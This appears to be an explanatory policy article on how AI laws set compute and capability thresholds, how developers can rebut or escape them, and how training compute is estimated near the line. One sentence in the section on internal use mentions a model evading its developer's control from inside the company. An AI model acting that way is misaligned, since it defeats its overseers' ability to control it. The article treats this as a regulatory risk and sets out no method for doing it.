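# Exemption procedures for AI models near compute and capability thresholds

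## Thresholds, presumptions and exemptions: the basics

An exemption procedure for AI models is a legal process for excusing a particular model, or the company behind it, from duties that would otherwise apply. Such procedures are needed because lawmakers mostly identify the most powerful models by a single number, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Executive Order 14110, which US President Joe Biden issued in 2023, set one ten times higher, at 10^26. A model above the threshold will sometimes pose no unusual danger, and its developer will want an exemption. Some models below it will be unusually dangerous, so regulators also want a way to apply the rules to them.

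### What the number counts

The models these laws target are very large sets of numerical values, called parameters, arranged in a structure called an architecture. Training exposes a model to data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to improve its output. A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Its developer then refines it in post-training, for instance by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task to strengthen the behaviour that produced them.

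Compute is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step, such as multiplying two numbers, in the format that computers use for decimals. Laws count the total over training, while chip makers quote FLOP per second, which measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can run at 312 trillion FLOP per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a developer would need 10,000 such chips for a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed. At the rental prices the paper assumes, computing for the main training run would cost roughly $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26.

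Under the Executive Order, a company planning a training run above 10^26 FLOP had to report it, whatever the finished model could do. The AI Act bases its heaviest duties on capabilities. These duties apply to providers of general-purpose models (those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classes these as models with systemic risk. Because capabilities are hard to measure directly, Article 51(2) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

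A presumption is a legal conclusion that follows automatically from a fact and holds until someone disproves it. A developer can therefore rebut a presumption by proving that its model is weak. Under a plain trigger, that proof has no effect unless the law separately gives someone the power to exempt the model.

### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), gives four reasons for relying on compute. It shares its main title and one author with the paper by Heim and Koessler.

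The most important reason to use compute as a threshold is that it tracks capability. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, that link pretraining compute to how well a model predicts text. In the JRC report's plot of 231 language models, the larger runs reach lower error. Better prediction tends to bring better performance on other tasks. Developers also plan large training runs in detail and can estimate the total compute from the size of the model and the amount of data, so they can notify a regulator before the model exists. Outsiders can check the figure, at least in principle, because a cloud company that rents out chips can tell how many ran and for how long without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold steers the duties towards companies that can afford them.

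None of the four directly concerns danger. According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is loose. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter to identify which models regulators should examine, and that the examination should determine which safety measures a model needs. They would let some precautions apply once a model reaches the threshold, provided that developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary, which is already the principle of an exemption procedure.

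Some critics would discard the filter too. Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* contrasts compute with bank size as a legal trigger. Banks generally want to grow, even though the law attaches extra duties to size. Compute is an expense that AI developers would cut even without a law, so a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. A threshold that rises with the frontier then misses smaller models that reach the same abilities a little later, while a fixed one gradually covers much of the industry. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published later that year, replies that without a cheap filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, and startups would suffer most. This is a good argument for having some filter, but it gives much less support to any particular number, and the numbers have become outdated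 quickly.

### Why the line ages

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling because of better algorithms and better data, and data probably matters more than researchers used to think. Nobody knows the rate precisely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess was a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate. Ho acknowledges that the evidence is poor, because developers seldom publish their compute, benchmarks stop being informative after a few years, and the published estimates do not fully capture gains from post-training.

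Even so, the range matters for law, because a legislature that writes a compute threshold into a statute can't be sure whether the number will correspond to the same capabilities for months or years. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 a year from now. The same drop would take a little over three years at a factor of 2, and about seven months at a factor of 50.

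Post-training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler (2024) wrote that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pretraining compute and recommended not counting it. In 2025, Erben and colleagues cited DeepSeek-R1, whose developer spent about 20% of its compute on post-training and got a disproportionately large gain in reasoning. According to a finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

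In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them far less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家, which reported this in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the recommendation more credible. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that the compute count includes reinforcement learning, and a reply there points out that "most" means the company's largest models could still have exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

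Erben and colleagues had recommended the opposite, that the EU raise its line to 10^26 FLOP. They feared that 10^25 would sweep in too many older models, and they thought regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Both positions respond to a real problem. Training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, which pushes more and more ordinary models over a fixed line, while efficiency gains let some advanced models stay under it. On the Anthropic figures, though, the higher EU line would now leave out models that Erben and colleagues clearly wanted to catch, and the EU would depend on its power to designate models individually. They did count on that power, writing that the threshold "does not need to be perfect" because the Act offers this second route.

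### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold triggers duties when a model reaches a certain level of measured or expected ability, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Some capability thresholds are absolute, such as those in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each name levels of ability at which stronger security and deployment controls begin. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares these frameworks with legal compute thresholds. Other capability thresholds are relative to the state of the art. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is one of these, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes another, covering general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The difference matters for exemptions because a model whose abilities stay the same will leave a relative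 category as others overtake it, but will remain in an absolute one.

Regulators want a capability threshold because capability is more closely tied than compute to the harm they care about. It can justify imposing duties on a capable model trained with little compute and easing them for a weak model trained with a lot. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) uses compute to identify models that deserve scrutiny and capability to help decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

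But a capability test needs a trained model, costs money, and can mislead. Heim and Koessler note that a developer might lower a model's score on a benchmark without making it much less capable. Tests can also miss abilities that nobody has thought to look for. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026 that new abilities in mathematics and hacking had emerged as models got better at predicting text, and that no one could have known in advance when they would appear. A developer who seeks an exemption based on test results can therefore show only that the model lacks the abilities tested.

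Pachocki suggested basing shared limits partly on perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, which sits between compute and capability in the chain. Perplexity shares a weakness with compute. Kaplan (2026) explains for Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison, in which GPT-4.5 predicts text better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149 on the capability index that Anthropic uses. A limit on perplexity alone would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Limits based on any early, easily measured quantity are likely to lead to some mistakes of this sort, and the law has to provide for them.

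### Two errors and three models

A threshold can cover a harmless model, which wastes the developer's money and the time of a regulator that may have few people able to evaluate models. It can also miss a dangerous model, which exposes the public to harm. Lowering the threshold makes the first mistake more common and the second less common.

Three hypothetical models illustrate this. Model A took 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and is far behind the best models. Model B took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and matches the best models on some tasks. Model C is Model B after another company has trained it further, bringing its total training compute to 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP.

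The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP includes Model A and excludes Model B, which is the wrong result if the aim is to cover the more capable model. Model C is also above the threshold, but neither company did 10^25 FLOP of training itself, so someone has to decide whose training counts and who must meet the obligations. All three models are below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Model A's developer has every reason to report the error to the regulator and can supply the evidence, but Model B's developer has no commercial reason to come forward. If the regulator only considers requests for relief, it will correct errors like A's and miss errors like B's, so it also needs the power and staff to look for models like B.

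### Kinds of relief

"Exemption" covers several legal devices, and they differ most in who makes the decision.

| Kind of relief | Who decides | What the decision turns on | What it frees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal of a presumption | The regulator, on the developer's evidence | Whether the legal conclusion is false for this model | One model |
| Exemption on application | The regulator, at the developer's request | Whether the case meets a test for release | One model or developer |
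| Self-certification | The developer, subject to later checks | The developer's own signed finding | One model |
| Categorical carve-out | The legislature, in advance | Membership of a class, such as open-source models, research or small companies | Everyone in the class |
| Transition period | The legislature, in advance | Dates | Everyone covered, for a limited time |
| Change of the threshold | The legislature, or a regulator acting under powers it has delegated | The state of the technology | Every model between the old line and the new |

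In both a rebuttal and an exemption on application, a developer writes to a regulator and asks to be excused from duties, but the regulator has a different question to answer in each. In a rebuttal, Model A's developer argues that the model does not have the capabilities the law presumes, and the regulator decides whether that is true. In an application for exemption, the duties do apply, and the developer asks the regulator to lift them anyway, perhaps on conditions or for a fixed time. The regulator then has to judge whether lifting them would be acceptable, which leaves more room for discretion and pressure.

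Self-certification is faster than prior review because the developer doesn't have to wait for a decision. The developer also knows the model better than any official does. But it has the strongest motive to reach a convenient conclusion, and if the law requires the certificate before training, it must vouch for a model that does not yet exist. Without prior review, regulators have to rely on penalties for false or careless certificates.

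Carve-outs are common in other fields. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of US labour law, where a business with under $500,000 in annual gross revenue falls below the coverage threshold and is exempt from certain record-keeping duties. Carve-outs are easy to administer because a company only has to show that it belongs to the exempt class. In AI, however, belonging to the class may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. An open-source licence does not make a model less capable, and a small company can further train a large company's model, as happened with Model C. Compute thresholds already contain a rough carve-out by size, since training costs money, but it weakens every year as computing gets cheaper.

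A transition period delays duties without changing a model's classification. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025.

Moving the threshold is the least precise of these tools. The AI Act provides for the Commission to update the threshold as the technology changes, and Erben and colleagues suggest a review twice a year. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would remove Model A from coverage without an individual review. It would also remove Model C, which the Commission would then have to designate individually to cover again.

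## Which laws use thresholds, and what relief each offers

Among current threshold laws, only the EU AI Act gives developers a formal way to argue that a particular model above the threshold should be exempt from the heavier duties. California, New York and Illinois set a threshold ten times higher and have no such procedure. South Korea also uses the higher threshold, but adds conditions that even a very large model may not meet. As of December 2026, developers already have duties under the EU, Californian and South Korean laws. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will phase in its duties between that date and the start of 2028.

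### The EU's two lines

The AI Act uses compute to identify two groups of models. For the wider group, general-purpose models, the European Commission has chosen 10^23 FLOP as an indicator. Its guidelines treat a model above that figure as general-purpose if it can also generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much compute. A model above 10^23 FLOP may still fall outside the Act's definition if it can do only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and a smaller model may meet the definition if it handles a wide range of tasks competently. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

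Providers of ordinary general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. None of these duties requires the provider to test whether the model is dangerous.

The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, which includes later training and some data generation as well as the main run. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can include a rebuttal of the presumption in the notification, and the Commission decides whether to accept it.

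Neither group has a revenue test, so a start-up that trains one very large model must run the same evaluations as Google. The rules apply to any provider, wherever it is based, that places a model on the EU market through a download, a cloud service, a programming interface or a finished product.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so they have a strong reason to seek relief. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, regardless of the models' capabilities.

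### Three American states, one definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, contains the definitions that New York and Illinois now share. A frontier model is a broadly trained, general and adaptable model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier model. Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the threshold by training in an integer format. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run intended to use that much computing, so the label can apply before the model exists.

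The company's duties then depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

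A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It has to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments in its reports, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law, but only large ones face its civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

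The label applies to the company, but most of the duties apply to individual frontier models. A developer with one model above 10^26 FLOP needs a transparency report for that model but not for its smaller ones, even if a smaller one is more capable. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not need a report under the statute, based on figures that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that December.

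New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, ended up with the same definitions after a revision. The bill as introduced in the New York State Senate defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for at least one frontier model and more than $100 million on training frontier models overall. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and a heavily revised version, which adopted California's revenue test, on 27 March 2026. Outsiders can check revenue more easily than spending, but a revenue test treats a richly funded laboratory with few customers as a small company, which a spending test would not.

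The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is stricter than California's in some respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts. Filing it is similar to applying for a licence, except that the state does not assess the model.

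Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers' safety practices. The requirement for disclosure statements and the ban on false statements take effect in January 2027, and the remaining duties a year later. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are roughly right, the three laws will soon cover many models that are far from the frontier.

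### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which the government can amend without new legislation. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. It also requires that the system use the most advanced AI technology available and pose broad and serious risks to people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. An operator whose system meets all three conditions has to identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

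A system like Model A, scaled up tenfold, would be above Korea's compute threshold but might still be exempt because it doesn't use the most advanced technology. This exemption has much the same effect as the EU's rebuttal, but the operator first judges for itself whether it qualifies, and a dispute arises only if the ministry investigates. The Act does let operators ask the ministry to rule on whether a system is "high-impact" AI, a separate category that depends on use in sensitive fields such as health care or hiring, not on compute.

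A foreign operator must also appoint a domestic representative if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won (around $20,000).

| Law and status in December 2026 | Compute trigger | Size or market condition | Main duties | Way out for a single model above the line |
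|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models; in force | 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator, plus ability to generate language, images or video | Placed on the EU market; no revenue test | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Lack of generality; the provider judges first, and the Commission can disagree |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk; in force | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Placed on the EU market; no revenue test | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Rebuttal; the Commission decides |
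| California, SB 53; in force | More than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later training | Heavier duties above $500 million in group revenue | Reports on models and incidents; for large developers, a risk framework | None; only the legislature can change the definition |
| New York, RAISE Act; from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, with a link to New York | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and fees for large developers | None by application; academic research at the state's colleges is exempt |
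| Illinois; phased in from January 2027 to January 2028 | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement, fees and annual audits for large developers | None in the definitions, which the legislature can change |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act; in force, fines suspended | At least 10^26 FLOP, cumulative | No revenue test for the safety duties | Risk management, incident response, reports to the ministry | Failing either of the two other conditions; the operator judges first, and the ministry can investigate |

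### How the states manage without applications

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets developers apply for relief, and no official in either state can grant it. The Illinois definitions also apply automatically. Early versions of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have let developers certify their own exemptions before training, but legislators removed that option before passing the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a weaker form of self-exemption in the July 2025 version of SB 53, which let a large developer's safety protocol leave out models that posed no material catastrophic risk, as long as the developer published how it made the exclusions. The final law dropped this option and confined the framework to frontier models.

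Developers can manage without an exemption partly because the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, as a later California State Assembly analysis points out. Developers have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, so a company with a weak model can say that it is weak, give its evidence and comply at modest cost. The lack of an exemption will be more expensive in Illinois, where a large developer will have to pay for an audit every year even if its only frontier model has fallen far behind.

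The revenue limit largely replaces individual exemptions. Small companies do not have to write a framework, and they need no one's permission to be exempt. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a large group cannot avoid the requirement by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with few sales. But the limit reflects a company's ability to pay and is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. Unlike the EU, California gave no agency the power to designate such a model.

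Periodic review is the other substitute. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These sensible criteria count against case-by-case exemptions, which are slower, more complicated and harder to verify from outside.

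The department can only advise. The July 2025 draft would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, though not to include poorly funded developers or those well behind the frontier. That power was removed, so every correction needs a vote of the legislature. Starting in 2028, New York's regulator will issue annual reports recommending amendments, and the Illinois text calls for similar reports from 2029. A developer that thinks the threshold is wrong for its model therefore has to persuade legislators to change it for everyone.

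California also offers a limited form of substituted compliance for incident reporting. Its Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal rules, California treats it as complying with the state rules. The developer doesn't need approval, but breaking the federal rules becomes a violation of state law.

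New York's version is similar, although developers must still send the state copies of their incident reports. The engrossed Illinois bill, the text the Senate passed before enactment, goes further by letting developers satisfy the whole act if they comply with a federal standard that includes independent audits. In every case the model stays covered, and the developer swaps one set of duties for another.

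California's SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

### Open source, research and internal use

Some relief depends on the kind of release or activity. The widest example is the EU's treatment of open-source models, whose providers need not keep technical documentation for authorities, supply documentation to downstream companies or appoint an EU representative. To qualify, a provider must release the model free of charge under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its parameters, architecture and usage information. Providers must still produce a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The Commission reasons that open models support research and already provide much of the transparency that the documents are meant to secure.

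An open-source model loses all this relief if it is classified as having systemic risk. Regulators can see how an open model was built, but its developer can't withdraw copies that other people have downloaded. If Model A's developer releases it openly and the Commission accepts the rebuttal that it lacks high-impact capabilities, the developer avoids the systemic-risk duties and also regains the open-source relief.

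The American state laws offer no similar relief to open-source developers. They define deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the parameters counts. An open-source developer whose training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP has the same reporting duties as a company that sells access.

The AI Act excludes models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, and it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, which may be well before release. A company planning a commercial launch therefore can't rely on the research exclusion to delay notification until launch.

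SB 53 has no general research exemption either. Its only allowance is that giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can send a model to independent testers without first publishing a transparency report. The engrossed Illinois bill has the same allowance and also covers access for research.

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI, and Empire AI, a public research computing consortium. The exemption would not cover a university in another state whose model operates in New York, or a company founded by a professor. Few universities can afford a training run above 10^26 FLOP, so the exemption will matter little for now.

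Developers sometimes keep their strongest models for their own staff, but in the EU these models often still fall under the rules. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that writes the code for a commercial service could meet the first test, and one that screens job applicants could meet the second.

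The Act is less clear about purely internal use that does neither. Its introductory recitals exempt such use for ordinary general-purpose models but add that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties, so a provider could still dispute that those obligations apply. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites legal work finding that the Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how the duties would apply to running such models.

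California's law is clearer. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a frontier model as well as releasing it, and large developers must report on internal use. This makes sense because a thief can steal an unreleased model, and a model can evade its developer's control from inside the company.

### Federal law and the fight over preemption

The United States has no federal statute with a frontier threshold. The closest equivalent was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which set reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order offered no individual exemptions, but the Secretary of Commerce could have replaced both thresholds with different technical conditions by administrative action. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the three state laws still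 use the 10^26 threshold.

Under Trump's own order of 2 June 2026, federal agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency decides which are "covered frontier models". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) explains that developers can work with the government to find out whether a model in training meets the threshold. This is an individual determination based on capability, but the framework is voluntary, so companies have no duty from which they might need relief. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* stresses that the order must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or clearance before release. A compulsory version would be difficult to contest, because developers could not see the test.

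The more important federal question is preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law on the same subject. If Congress preempted the state frontier laws, it would release every developer from them at once. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones within 90 days. It also made states with onerous laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. The Justice Department had its task force by January 2026, but Commerce's list was still outstanding that spring, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

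An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress. By late November it had done neither, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's, which regulates AI in decisions about matters like jobs and credit and has no compute threshold. Colorado replaced that law with a milder one before any court ruled on the challenges to it. Political and legal pressure can therefore weaken a state law even when the preemption argument against it is untested. But California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws still stand, and a developer that ignored them in the hope of future preemption would be taking a considerable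 risk.

In Congress, the leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would bring the three states' frontier rules under federal law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

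On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changes this to "floor preemption". Federal rules would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The election results favour the revision, since *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January. A developer could then face a federal threshold and several state ones. Trahan has not yet published the revised bill's full text. It will matter who decides whether a state law is more protective, particularly when it is stricter than the federal rules on audits but looser on incident reports.

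## Counting training compute near the line

A developer needs to estimate its model's training compute to know which duties apply, and near a threshold the answer can depend on the estimation method. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two methods. Providers may use either, or one of their own, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. The Commission expects a first estimate before the main pretraining run starts. Providers whose estimate is below the threshold should then keep monitoring their actual and planned compute throughout the model's life.

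The version of these guidelines dated 18 July 2025 seems to be the current one. It was still the only version on the European Commission's download page in late August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm note, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but it describes the 2025 text. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has separately published answers to common questions, some of them about compute thresholds, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Those answers supplement the guidelines. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines, so a developer close to the threshold should check the download page before relying on them.

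### The hardware estimate

The first method works from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, meaning the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve.

Model A's developer used 4,096 chips for 80 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100. Eighty days is 6,912,000 seconds, so at full speed the chips would have performed 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, they would have performed 1.4 × 10^25. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

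Utilisation is usually the least certain input. Erben and colleagues put the normal range for language models at 20% to 60%. Across that range, Model A's total would run from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25, crossing the EU threshold at about 36%. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, but a developer should use its own measurements when it has them.

Entering the wrong peak speed can also cause a large error, because peak speed depends on the number format. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts operations the same at any precision, so a developer that trains in 8-bit but enters the 16-bit peak will report about half its real compute.

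### The architecture estimate

The second method works from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the factor of six. Model B has 10^11 parameters and its developer trained it on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, so its total is 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. A token counts each time the model processes it, so in one of the Commission's examples, where a developer goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times, D is about 10 trillion.

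The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters per token, and Erben and colleagues would count only those. Suppose a model has 10^12 parameters and uses a tenth of them per token. Training it on Model B's data would take about as much compute as Model B did, but entering the full parameter count would give 9.0 × 10^25, ten times too much. The formula also leaves out some extra computation that long documents require, but this matters less. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

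If Model B's developer trains it on another 2 trillion tokens, this adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission. It can't start a new count for the new version, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model, even after release. Recital 111 of the AI Act mentions only compute used "prior to deployment", but I think the further training still counts because it takes place before the updated version is deployed. If a different company does the extra training, as with Model C, whether that company takes on a provider's duties depends on a separate rule based on one-third of the original compute.

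### Two methods, two answers

Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and architecture-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is more than the Commission's 30% margin. Hardware records tend to capture everything the chips did, including work that the Commission doesn't count, while the architecture formula covers only the training steps.

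If Model B's hardware estimate were 1.4 times its architecture estimate, it would be 1.26 × 10^25. Its developer would then have one figure below the threshold and one above it. The Commission doesn't ask for both figures, and only asks a provider that notifies to describe the method it used. A developer near the line therefore has a reason to prefer whichever method gives the lower estimate.

Two matching estimates may not be much of a check. Developers often calculate utilisation from tokens processed per second, using the model's architecture to convert tokens into operations. If they use that figure in the hardware formula, the chip count and peak speed cancel out, giving 6 × P × D again. An auditor who wants an independent check would need utilisation measured another way.

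Before training, the architecture estimate is steadier than the hardware estimate, because the developer has already chosen the model's size and the amount of data. The hardware estimate depends on a forecast of utilisation. If the chips perform better than forecast, a run with a fixed number of tokens will finish early with the same total compute, but a run with a fixed end date will use more than planned.

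### What the total includes

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It counts:

- pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other computation that directly updates the model's parameters
- generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model) that isn't publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards
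- training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point

It doesn't require providers to count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming, where testers try to make the model misbehave
- exploratory research and failed experiments that help only because staff learn from them
- training reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and other auxiliary models
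- training the larger "teacher" model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs
- recomputation, where chips repeat part of a calculation to save memory

Counting discarded samples can put a model over the line. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. Suppose Model B's 15 trillion training tokens include 1 trillion that its developer selected from 10 trillion generated by a model of the same size. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating all 10 trillion took 2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings Model B's total to 1.1 × 10^25. Counting only the selected tokens would give 9.2 × 10^24, which is below the line.

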